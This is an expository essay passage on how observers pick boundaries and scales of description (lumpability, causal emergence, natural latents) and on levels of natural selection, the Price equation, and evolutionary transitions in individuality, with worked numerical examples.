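Beck and Ramstead's algorithm gave a similar result for a simulated cell, in which initially disordered particles formed a nucleus and a membrane. They allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew structures like flagella, the algorithm gave it a new label. A biologist would say the same membrane had changed shape, so the algorithm is better at recognising kinds of organisation than at following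 an individual through its changes.

The result still depends heavily on the modeller's choices. Beck and Ramstead chose what to measure, the maximum number of objects, and how many summary variables each object could have. They also built the blanket structure into the model, so finding blankets in the data doesn't show that the data had to contain them. They claim only that good labels help with prediction, generalisation and compression, not that the objects have metaphysical significance. This supports the idea that observers who share the same measurements and a preference for simplicity would tend to prefer the same labels.

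The case is incomplete, because Beck and Ramstead say the present algorithm isn't reliable for prediction. It models the dynamics as linear, so it treats anything nonlinear as noise. Without new data, its labels for which elements are inside and which are outside soon become no better than guesses.

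## Choosing a scale of description

Someone who has decided where a system ends must still decide how much detail about it to keep. Three on–off switches have eight joint states, and there are 4,140 ways to sort those states into groups, each of them a coarse-graining. Sorting by how many switches are on gives four groups and might well be useful, but most of the other ways look random.

### Descriptions that predict themselves

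A coarse description is much easier to use if its present state alone is enough to predict its next state. The Ehrenfest model of a gas, in which *n* molecules occupy two connected chambers, has this property. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. For 40 molecules, a full list of which molecule is where has about a trillion possible states, while the number of molecules in the left chamber can take only 41 values. If that number is *z*, it falls by one with probability *qz/n*, rises by one with probability *q(n − z)/n*, and otherwise stays the same. For fixed *n* and *q*, these probabilities depend only on *z*, not on which molecules are in the left chamber.

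The gas is a Markov chain, a system whose present state fixes the probabilities of its next state. Let p(i→j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j. The groups predict themselves if, for every choice of groups A and B,

Σ p(i→j), summed over all j in B, is the same for every i in A

A chain that meets this condition is strongly lumpable. If the grouping works only for certain starting probabilities, the chain is weakly lumpable.

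We can use the condition to tell which details matter. Suppose there are only two molecules, and one is sticky, so that it is half as likely to move when picked at random. If the left chamber holds one molecule, the chamber empties at the next step with probability *q*/2 if that molecule is ordinary and *q*/4 if it is sticky. The probabilities for the next count therefore no longer depend only on the current count, but they do again if we count the two kinds separately.

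A process with memory needs more than its present value. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s, and its 1s always come in runs of even length. After 01 the next symbol must be 1, but after 011 it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. What matters is whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield's causal states generalise this idea. Two past sequences belong to the same causal state if

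p(future | first past) = p(future | second past) for every possible future

After the machine has printed a 0, it has two causal states, "odd" and "even". No coarser grouping of its past sequences predicts as well. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up an ε-machine, the simplest mechanism that could have produced the sequence. The name "causal" can mislead, because the states are guaranteed to predict the results of interventions only if one observes the whole system.

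Once someone has decided what to measure, the causal states follow from the probabilities, and no further choice is necessary. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, used them to compare levels of description. Their model of a good level is software. A program that adds two numbers gives the same result whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing. If X is the detailed process and Z a coarse-graining of it, Z is informationally closed when

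I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Krakauer and colleagues used informational closure to relate a system to its environment, whereas Rosas and colleagues use it to relate two descriptions of the same system. They also define causal closure, in which every distinction in the detailed past that affects Z's future also appears in Z's own past. They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. A weaker condition, computational closure, requires only that each causal state of Z be a group of causal states of X.

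A system can have several closed levels at once. One of their examples is a walker who moves at random around a network of nodes, with strong links inside each community and weak links between communities. If the network has two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, the walker's position can be described by its node (80 states), its community (five states), or the size of its community (two states). In each description, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state in that description. This closure is exact only because all the strong links are equal in strength, as are all the weak ones. Simon's nearly decomposable building is approximately closed.

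The third description in this example groups together communities that may have little contact with each other. It works well for choosing a scale but not for locating a boundary, since nobody would call "the 20-node communities" one object.

There are also closed levels that few observers could use. In another example from Rosas and colleagues, each cell in a ring becomes 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among itself and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Each cell is counted in the updates of three cells, so if the total number of 1s is odd it stays odd, and if it is even it stays even. Whether the total is odd or even is therefore a closed level containing 1 bit. But if all starting patterns are equally likely, an observer who misses even one cell learns nothing about that bit.

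Pure noise is closed too, because nothing at any level predicts it. Rosas and colleagues address this by comparing ε-machines. Pure noise counts as trivial because its ε-machine has a single causal state. Two exact copies of a process count as one level because they have the same ε-machine. The odd-or-even level of the ring passes this test. *Emergence* (2025), a review across several sciences, questions how closure relates to novelty, another common criterion for emergence.

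### More bits at a coarser scale

Erik Hoel wants a reason to say that a coarse description is better than the detailed one, and not merely adequate. With Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, he argued in 2013 that causes can be stronger at a coarser scale, which they called causal emergence. Their measure is effective information:

EI = I(X;X′), with every state of X equally likely

X is the present state and X′ is the next one. The calculation treats X as if someone had set it at random, instead of using the states that happen to occur. This separates causes from mere predictors. *A primer on causal emergence* gives the example of swimwear sales in June, which may predict air conditioner sales in July, although changing one would not change the other.

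Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth, it stays there. If we set the system to each state equally often, all four are equally likely at the next step, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty in three cases out of four and none in the other, an average of 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states together, the system has two states and never leaves either. Its effective information is then 1 bit, which is higher than for the four-state description.

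The extra 0.19 bits comes entirely from changing how often someone sets each state. The only information that carries over from one step to the next is whether the system is in the fourth state. When all four states are equally likely, this information has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Making the two groups equally likely raises it to 1 bit. The detailed description also scores 1 bit if someone sets the fourth state half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Any gain from grouping must come from such a change, because grouping can never increase mutual information if the underlying probabilities stay the same.

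*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) offers a defence based on channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel can carry if the sender chooses the best mix of inputs. A coarse description avoids noise by treating states with unpredictable differences as one, much as a sender avoids it by using an error-correcting code. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, which the coarse description reaches.

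Critics reply that capacity is the most a channel could transmit, and that a natural system may transmit less because nothing ensures that its surroundings push it into the two groups equally often. If they push it into all four states equally often, it transmits only 0.81 bits. This objection seems right about strength, but the grouping is still a good one because it keeps everything that persists, whichever probabilities we use.

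The original theory could also group states with different effects. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease, but its two main components affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which component is raised. To give such a group a single effect, the theory averaged over all its detailed states with equal weight, which critics found arbitrary.

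The philosopher Joe Dewhurst raises a different objection in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020). He points out that anyone who intervenes on a group of states also intervenes on the details underneath. If the coarse level had gained causal power, something at the detailed level should have changed as well, but only the description has changed. He concludes that the gain is epistemic, in that it concerns what we can explain and predict. He compares it to what Dennett calls real patterns, which are regularities that allow a more efficient description. An epistemic gain may be enough for choosing a scale.

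### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges the criticism of equal probabilities and replaces effective information with two more basic quantities. A cause is sufficient to the degree that it makes its effect probable, and necessary to the degree that the effect is improbable without it. The versions for a whole system with *n* states are

determinism = 1 − (average uncertainty about the next state, given the present one) / log₂ n

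specificity = (entropy of the next state overall) / log₂ n

The score is determinism + specificity − 1. This equals the old effective information divided by its largest possible value, log₂ *n*. In the four-state example, determinism is 0.41 and specificity is 1, so the detailed description scores 0.41. The two-group description scores 1.

Hoel still recommends equal probabilities at each scale. Otherwise, he says, measuring how strongly a light switch affects a bulb would mean weighting by the number of atoms in each. But the gain no longer depends on this choice. If we set the fourth state half the time in both descriptions, both carry 1 bit, but the four-state description scores 0.5 because its 1 bit is divided by log₂ 4 = 2, while the two-state description scores 1 because its 1 bit is divided by log₂ 2 = 1. The new score measures how much of a description's capacity for detail helps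 with prediction. That is a sensible reason to prefer the coarser description, though it has more to do with economy than with extra causal power.

The revised measure detects gains that the old one missed. Suppose eight states form two sets of four, and the system moves at random within whichever set it is in. Grouping each set into one state leaves effective information at 1 bit, so the old theory detected no emergence, but the new score rises from 0.33 to 1. The revised theory also discards inconsistent groupings. A random walker released from any detailed state must have the same probabilities in both descriptions over the next five steps. This rules out groups whose members affect other groups differently, as the components of cholesterol do.

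The older theory selected the single scale with the highest score, but the new one measures how much each step adds along a path from fine to coarse. In the four-state system, a path might first group two of the three wandering states and then add the third. The score rises from 0.41 to 0.58 and then to 1, so the first step contributes 0.17 and the second 0.42. Hoel calls a system more complex if its gains are spread more evenly over many scales.

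But the choice of which pair to join is purely conventional, because nothing in the dynamics favours joining the first two wandering states rather than the last two. The intermediate scale is still credited with 0.17. Hoel concedes that the results depend on the path chosen, and that combining all the possible paths remains to be done. The number of groupings also grows so fast that the search can only be approximate for large systems.

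The preference for coarse scales disappears if each state in the detailed dynamics leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one, because the detailed description then already scores 1. The fundamental laws may well be like this, in which case the noise in most scientific models reflects what observers leave out. Hoel replies that this would hold only for a model of the entire universe, and that nobody could intervene on the universe from outside. This is a fair defence of using the measure in science. It also suggests that the preference is convergent, because it depends on observers having incomplete models.

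### Summaries that different observers can translate

Two observers who predict equally well might still think in quite different terms. A latent variable, such as the bias of a coin, is something an observer doesn't see directly but uses to explain what it does see. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two observers, Alice and Bob, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. They assume that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, and that each observer's latent variable fully explains any dependence between X₁ and X₂.

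A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0 (mediation)

H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0 (redundancy)

Mediation means that the observations are independent given Λ. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to determine Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. One can measure it in any reasonably large region, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in a distant one.

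The main theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observations determines any variable redundant between them. Suppose Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant. Alice's variable can then be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two results always match. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Alice's variable has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

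If Alice's variable is natural, she can therefore be certain it is a function of Bob's. No other kind of variable gives her this guarantee, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially explains any dependence between the two. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are the same up to relabeling.

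Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which amounts to which side came up more often. Someone who sees only the second batch can usually guess this median, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem allows for such errors, and here it guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

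Neither variable is exactly natural. The median leaves out too much, since a batch with 510 heads and one with 900 have the same median but lead to very different expectations about further flips. Two batches from the same coin share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 of them. The exact bias is more precise than a batch can reveal, because an estimate from 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin is typically off by 1 or 2 percentage points. A rounded bias comes closer to meeting both conditions, but somebody has to choose how much to round.

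Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. In the line of people who pass on a message and mishear it one time in ten, the first two versions share 0.53 bits of information. But no fact about the message can be worked out with certainty from each version separately, so only a constant is exactly redundant. An exact natural latent exists only when the observations share a value that accounts for all the dependence between them.

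### What the observers can measure

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are three independent fair bits. If Alice observes the pair (*a*, *c*) and then the pair (*b*, *c*), her natural latent is *c*. If Bob observes (*a*, *b*) and then (*a*, *c*), his is *a*. Both have seen all three bits, but knowing one observer's latent reveals nothing about the other's.

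The same thing could happen with ordinary measurements, as in Simon's building. To explain why temperature readings at two moments are related, an observer needs the temperature of every cubicle if the moments are a minute apart, but little more than the average temperature of each room if they are hours apart. Natural latents give a good description for each interval, but the observer has to choose which interval to use.

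Critics of the idea that some abstractions are natural generalise this point. For any summary, however strange, one can define as many variables as one likes that depend on it, so the number of variables a summary helps to predict cannot by itself show that it is natural. We can call temperature more natural than some arbitrary combination of molecular positions only if we already care more about some variables than others.

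A defender can reply that the world limits which variables observers can measure. Pressure pushes on anything with a surface, so it is hard to imagine creatures that live in a gas and have no use for it. This is plausible, and it resembles the earlier argument that organisms track quantities a sense organ can respond to. But it is an argument about bodies and environments, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

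Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why observers with the same observations might favour natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between the observations, which suits a predictor that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest variable recoverable from either observation alone, which suits a predictor that sometimes loses one of its inputs. Wentworth and Lorell present both reasons as intuitive expectations, not as theorems about how minds develop.

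### Neural networks as separate observers

Researchers can use artificial neural networks to test whether observers converge, because they can inspect the networks' internal states directly. As evidence of convergence, Wentworth and Lorell cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different modern networks largely arrive at common internal representations. They also mention that engineers can often graft part of one network onto another, or merge two networks into one.

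Researchers can measure such agreement by showing two networks the same 1,000 pictures and recording the internal state each picture produces. For each picture, they list the ten others with the closest internal states in each network and count how many appear on both lists. Two unrelated lists would share only 0.1 pictures on average, so even a modest overlap is a sign of shared structure.

A large overlap would still be limited evidence for natural latents. It would show that both networks treat the same pictures as similar, but not that either contains a variable that meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. Modern networks also learn from much the same human-made text and pictures, and networks that engineers merge may have started as copies of a single trained network, so their agreement is weak evidence for much the same reason that agreement among humans is. A stronger test would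 compare networks that learned from different kinds of measurements of the same environment. If they arrived at the same summaries, the choice of measurements could not fully explain the agreement.

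## How natural selection makes units at new levels

Evolutionary biology gives a reason to prefer some boundaries and scales over others that, unlike observers' reasons, does not depend on anyone's predictions. Natural selection can shape whole rabbits because they compete with one another and leave offspring, which left halves of rabbits do not. An entity is a unit of selection if differences in survival and reproduction at its level drive evolution.

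Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in these rates. These conditions don't require organisms, so even molecules can meet them. In test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, an enzyme copied strands of RNA, sometimes with errors. With a substance that slows copying, one mutant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute.

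Natural selection can act at several levels at once. Some house mice carry a chromosome variant that males with one copy pass to more than half of their offspring, so selection among chromosomes favours it. Selection among mice opposes it, because mice with two copies die or are sterile. Selection among populations also opposes it, because a small population dies out if a version that causes sterility takes over.

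Genes can also be considered the units of selection, since their copies last for many generations while every organism dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains how Richard Dawkins and others distinguished replicators from vehicles. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure by copying. A vehicle, such as a deer, is a relatively discrete thing that carries replicators and helps to preserve and spread them. The philosopher David Hull preferred the term "interactor", which he used for anything that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and thereby causes some replicators to spread more than others. A deer can be the interactor while its genes are the replicators, so "selection acts on organisms" and "genes are the units" can both be true. The dispute over group selection is mostly about whether groups are interactors.

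### The two-level Price equation

Groups matter most in explaining altruism, which in biology means behaviour that lowers an individual's fitness (its number of offspring) and raises the fitness of others. George Price found a general way to separate selection within groups from selection between them.

Let *z* be 1 for an altruist and 0 for anyone else, and let *w* be an individual's fitness. If offspring have the same type as their parents, altruists' share of the next generation is E(wz)/w̄, where E is the average over all individuals and w̄ is average fitness. Subtracting the present share, z̄, gives the change:

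Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄ z̄] / w̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Now suppose the population consists of groups of equal size. Let W be the average fitness in an individual's group and Z the altruists' share of that group. We can write *w* as W + (w − W) and *z* as Z + (z − Z). Within each group the deviations average zero, so the cross terms vanish and the covariance splits in two:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov within each group (w, z)]

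For example, two groups might have 100 members each, with 80 altruists in one and 20 in the other. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10, each altruist loses 1, and every member gains 5 times the proportion of altruists in their group.

| | Group with 80 altruists | Group with 20 altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 13 | 10 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 14 | 11 |
| Average | 13.2 | 10.8 |
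| Altruists' share in the next generation | 78.8% | 18.5% |

The share of altruists falls within both groups, but 1,240 of the 2,400 offspring are altruists, so their overall share rises from 50% to 51.7%. The groups average 1.2 offspring above and below the overall mean of 12, and their shares of altruists are 0.3 above and below 0.5, so the between-group term is 1.2 × 0.3 / 12 = +0.030. Within each group the covariance is −1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16, so the within-group term is −0.16 / 12 = −0.013.

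The gain does not last if the groups never mix. Altruists reach about 59% of the population after eight generations and then decline. By then most individuals live in the more altruistic group, so little difference between the groups remains for selection to act on, and the altruists' share is still falling within both. Altruism can persist in a case like this only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups.

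### Whether the between-group term measures group selection

Suppose fast deer have 12 offspring and slow deer have 10, whatever herd they belong to. If two herds of equal size are 80% and 20% fast, the fast deer's overall share rises from 50% to 54.5% in the next generation. Price's equation attributes 1.6 of these 4.5 percentage points to differences between herds, although a deer's herd has no effect on how many offspring it has. George Williams warned in 1966 against confusing a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer. The faster herd does better only because more of its members are fast.

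We also can't use the equation to tell which groups are real. As Okasha (2004) notes in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, it would work just as well if an investigator had made the groups up. If we sort the 200 individuals in the first example into a pile of altruists and a pile of non-altruists, the whole change is "between groups", but if we make two piles with 50 altruists in each, the whole change is "within groups".

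Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson proposed defining groups by interaction. For a given trait, an organism's group consists of the individuals whose trait affects its fitness. This rules out arbitrary collections of organisms, but it makes a group's boundaries depend on the trait. The animals whose size affects a deer's fitness may not be the same ones whose parental care affects it.

Contextual analysis, a method that biologists borrowed from the social sciences, deals with the herds differently. It fits the regression

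w = α + β₁z + β₂Z + error

where β₁ is the effect of an individual's own trait, given its group, and β₂ is the effect of the group's composition on individuals with the same trait. The change then splits as

w̄ Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z)

For the deer, β₂ is zero, so the group component disappears. For the altruists, β₁ = −1 and β₂ = 5. The individual and group variances are 0.25 and 0.09, so individual selection contributes −0.021 and group selection +0.038. The total is the same as before, but both parts are larger in magnitude than those from Price's equation.

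Contextual analysis has trouble with soft selection. Okasha imagines five groups of ten organisms, containing 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 small members, with the rest large. Every group leaves 20 offspring, perhaps because resources are limited, but large members produce more than their share. Small organisms fall from 50% of the population to 29%. Price's between-group term is zero because all the groups leave the same number of offspring. But contextual analysis gives −0.35 for individual selection and +0.14 for group selection, because organisms of either size tend to do better among small neighbours.

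Okasha still preferred contextual analysis, though he admitted that it sounds strange to find group selection where all groups are equally fit. Both methods measure a group's fitness by counting offspring organisms. If groups themselves reproduce, one can count offspring groups instead, and he thinks only group selection in this second sense strictly requires groups to differ in fitness. A companion paper, *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (Okasha 2004), compared three methods and found none wholly satisfactory.

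By 2006 Okasha had come to think that Price's equation gives the right answer for soft selection. Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, replies that the equation gives the right answer for the wrong reason, since it can never detect by-products. Bourrat also rejects contextual analysis in these cases, arguing that it breaks the principle that the same cause always has the same effect, and recommends a hierarchical linear model from the social sciences. Okasha's numbers illustrate a related weakness. Being small reduces an organism's offspring by about 2.2 in the first group and 4.4 in the last, but the regression estimates a reduction of 2.8 in every group.

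Contextual analysis fails completely when every group is uniform. If one herd contains only fast deer and the other only slow deer, *z* equals *Z* for every animal, and no regression can separate their effects. Researchers would have to move deer between the herds and see whether the fitness of those deer changed.

### One change, three accounts

The rise in altruism from 50% to 51.7% has at least three correct descriptions. One is that a gene for altruism spreads because its carriers average 12.4 offspring, while non-carriers average 11.6. Another is that selection between groups raises the frequency of altruism by 3.0 percentage points, which outweighs the 1.3 points lost to selection within groups.

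The third description uses kin selection, W. D. Hamilton's theory that altruism spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the altruist, *b* is the benefit to others, and *r* is the degree to which the recipients resemble the altruist. In the example, *c* is 1, *b* is 5 and *r* is Var(Z)/Var(z) = 0.36 (counting each individual among its own group's beneficiaries). Altruism spreads because *rb* is 1.8, which is greater than *c*. Multiplying the difference of 0.8 by Var(z), which is 0.25, and dividing by the average fitness of 12 gives the same increase of 0.017.

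Pluralists conclude that the choice between these accounts is a matter of convenience. *Price's equation made clear* calls kin and group selection different ways of thinking about the same process, and describes their supporters' decades of argument as largely about nothing. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that the two accounts agree in practice because both require altruists to interact with other altruists more often than they would by chance. In kin selection this raises relatedness, *r*, and in group selection it makes groups more uniform inside and more different from one another.

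Realists answer that two accounts can agree about the total and still differ about its causes. Sober's test is to imagine moving an organism, otherwise unchanged, to a group with a different composition. An altruist that moves from the first group to the second goes from 13 offspring to about 10, while a fast deer that changes herds still has 12. This difference is a fact about the animals and doesn't depend on how anyone does the accounting.

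But the test supports group selection in particular less than realists need, because a kin-selection theorist can record the same fact by setting *b* at 5 for the altruists and 0 for the deer. So one can reasonably be a realist about whether neighbours affect one another's fitness and a pluralist about whether to call the result group selection. On that view, whether a loose, temporary group counts as a unit is partly a matter of convention.

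Few researchers defend either extreme. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) reviewed 94 studies of models of group and multilevel selection, and 68 of these discussed whether the competing accounts are equivalent. Researchers called the accounts equivalent without qualification in 12 studies and not equivalent in three. In another 14, they accepted the mathematical equivalence but thought the explanations differ, and in 39 they gave a mixed answer or said it depends on the case. One author made all the classification decisions, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact counts. Martins and Nomura also argue that some of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions, such as where selection acts and which entities have adaptations.

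### How a group becomes an individual

A rabbit is a group of cells, but we regard it as a single individual. Biologists call the change from a temporary group to an individual a transition in individuality, in which entities that once reproduced separately become parts of a new whole that reproduces. Most of the mechanisms that make this possible work by shrinking the within-group term of Price's equation.

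The simplest way to limit selection within groups is a single-cell bottleneck, in which every group grows from one cell. The group's members are then genetically identical apart from new mutations, so selection within the group has almost no variation to act on. Suppose the 100 altruists and 100 non-altruists of the earlier example lived in separate, uniform groups. The altruists would have 14 offspring each and the others 10, so the altruists' share of the population would rise from 50% to 58.3% in one generation, without falling within any group. A bottleneck also renews the differences between groups in each generation, because every cell of a new group inherits any mutation in the founding cell.

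A separate germ line limits what the remaining mutants can gain. Early in development, most animals set aside the cells that will produce eggs and sperm. A mutant liver cell may divide faster than its neighbours and form a tumour, but its descendants normally die with the animal. A few contagious cancers, such as one that spreads among Tasmanian devils, are exceptions. Plants generally don't set aside a germ line so early, so this mechanism helps but isn't essential.

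Policing reduces the benefit of cheating when a group still contains variation. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males, but other workers eat most of these eggs. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8 if the two workers have the same father and 1/8 if they don't. If the queen has mated equally with more than two males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons falls below 1/4, so more copies of her genes reach the next generation if she eats those eggs and rears the queen's sons.

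Organisms police their own genes in a similar way. One can treat an animal as a group with two members, the two versions of a gene that it inherited from its parents. Fair meiosis gives each version an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg, which makes their fitness equal and the within-group term zero. Organisms also limit conflict by inheriting mitochondria from only one parent, making damaged cells destroy themselves, and using their immune systems to attack some cancerous cells.

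A group can be predictable without being a unit of selection, so many biologists instead look for fitness decoupling as a sign that a transition has taken place. In fitness decoupling, groups become better at producing new groups even though their individual cells grow less well.

### Two laboratory transitions

In a long-running experiment by Ratcliff, Bozdag and colleagues, baker's yeast evolves under daily selection for larger size. The experimenters let each culture stand and transfer the cells that settle fastest to fresh liquid. This favours large clusters, which sink faster than small ones or single cells. The method is a powerful way to select directly on size, which many conditions in nature, such as predation, might also favour. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that the method does not copy any particular natural condition.

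Clusters of yeast cells can appear within a week. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, a single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* keeps daughter cells attached to their mothers, forming a branching cluster that resembles a snowflake. As the cluster grows, strain among its cells breaks off branches, which become new clusters. Every cell in a branch descends from the cell at its base, so each new cluster has passed through a single-cell bottleneck, which usually makes it clonal without any policing.

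Selection on clusters then produced traits that make sense only for a cluster. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that after 400 to 600 transfers, the yeast formed clusters 20,000 times larger and 10,000 times tougher than their ancestors. The clusters had become less densely packed, which reduced jamming between cells, and the bonds between mother and daughter cells had grown larger and stronger. Their branches had also become entangled, so breaking a cluster required breaking many bonds instead of one. In a different kind of yeast, whose separate cells stick together in clumps, large size evolved easily through stronger adhesion, with much less innovation.

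The first step is repeatable. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes similar selection on *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a dairy yeast whose lineage split from that of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Each day for 60 days, the experimenters let ten populations settle for seven minutes and kept the bottom 6.7% of each. Clusters had evolved in all ten by the tenth round, after about 70 generations.

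These experiments are good evidence that selection can act on clusters and give them new adaptations, but weaker evidence about later stages of a transition, because snowflake yeast is a model of multicellular life without specialised cells.

A second experiment, by Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2014), came closer to producing a germ line. It used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which runs short of oxygen in still liquid. As *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of clonal multicellular life cycles* explains, mutants that produce a glue form floating mats with exclusive access to the air. Cells inside a mat can then mutate and stop making the glue. These cells save resources and still benefit from the mat, but the mat collapses if there are too many of them.

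Hammerschmidt and colleagues compared two ways for mats to reproduce. In one, they removed the cheats and started new mats from glue-producing cells. In the other, they used the cheats as seeds, which swam away from a mat and left descendants, some of which mutated to produce glue again and founded the next mat. In both, descendants of surviving mats replaced those that had failed. When cheats served as seeds, the mats became better at leaving new mats while the fitness of their cells declined, and a genetic switch between the two cell types evolved. When the experimenters removed the cheats, no switch evolved and the fitness of mats did not become decoupled from that of their cells.

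The word "decoupling" can mislead here. If a mat of a million cells leaves two mats of a million cells each, the number of cells has doubled too. The fitness of mats and cells therefore can't diverge over a full generation of mats if mat size stays the same. Any decline in cell fitness must be in a narrower measure, such as how fast the cells grow within a mat. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which Hammerschmidt later co-wrote, discusses the limits of the decoupling metaphor. The mats did acquire a life cycle that serves the mat, however fitness is counted.

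### Ecological scaffolding

The experimenters provided much of that life cycle for the bacteria by deciding when mats reproduced and keeping them in separate vials. The first groups in nature would have had no such help. Selection among groups requires groups that vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, and *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* points out that these properties themselves need an evolutionary explanation.

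Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey proposed that the environment can at first supply the properties that groups need to evolve by natural selection. They call this ecological scaffolding. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes the essential ingredients as separate patches with limited resources and little movement between them. An imagined example is a pond where bacterial mats form around reeds. The reeds keep the mats apart, and if one mat collapses, cells from another can colonise the empty reed. The mats then have parents and offspring, although the cells have not evolved any trait for producing new mats.

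Suppose one strain of bacteria grows to 1,000 cells in a patch in five days, then runs out of food and shrinks to 50 cells by the tenth day, when the cells disperse. A slower strain still has 500 cells on that day. If each patch was started by a single cell, the slower strain sends out ten times as many colonists, so restraint spreads. In a mixed patch, the faster strain could eat the slower one's food. The faster strain would also win in separate patches if dispersal came on the fifth day. Both the separation of the patches and the timing of dispersal therefore affect which traits evolve.

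A group that depends on reeds isn't yet a full individual. *Scaffolding individuality* describes Bourrat's distinction between Darwinian-like individuals and Darwinian ones. Darwinian individuals have heritable differences in fitness and also internal mechanisms that police their members and keep the group distinct from others. Removing the reeds would test whether a group has such mechanisms. If the mats merge into a continuous film, the reeds were keeping them apart. If they stay separate and continue to reproduce, the cells now do what the reeds did.

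The scaffold can also be another organism. *Individuality Through Ecology* suggests that in transitions involving distantly related partners, one partner may provide the structure within which the other evolves, as a host cell could have done for the ancestors of mitochondria. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* speculates that humans and AI systems might one day form a partnership whose members replicate together.

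### Unity of purpose

A unit of selection is not necessarily an agent. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that biologists may treat an evolved organism as if it were pursuing a goal only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, normally its own fitness. A trait can have a function even if the organism lacks this unity, but only a whole organism can sensibly have a goal. For simple animals, the description is metaphorical. A honeybee that eats another worker's egg doesn't literally want the queen's offspring to survive.

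Mechanisms that suppress conflict therefore matter for agency as well as for selection. If a body's genes can spread only by helping the body reproduce, the body's traits will mostly work together. Clonal groups and well-policed insect colonies can meet the same condition, but a herd of fast deer usually won't. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of an earlier book of his, Okasha regards organisms, rather than genes or groups, as the main examples of biological agents because they show this unity most readily.

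A parasite can make its host's body serve the goals of two organisms. The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This serves the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's daytime foraging still serves the ant, so a biologist who attributes one goal to the whole body will misunderstand some of its behavior.

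Selfish genetic elements cause the same problem from inside the genome. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome that destroys sperm that lack it. Suppose an ordinary male would have 100 offspring and pass his X chromosome to 50 of them, while a male with the destructive X would have only 60 offspring but pass it to all of them. The chromosome gains ten copies even though the fly loses 40 offspring. Most of the fly's other traits, including its mating behaviour, still serve its reproduction, so Okasha concludes that the fly has a partial disunity of purpose.

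He also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. The gene could spread, although the killing defeats the mother's supposed goal of leaving surviving offspring. Selection would favor unlinked genes that suppress this gene. If they succeeded, they would restore her unity of purpose.

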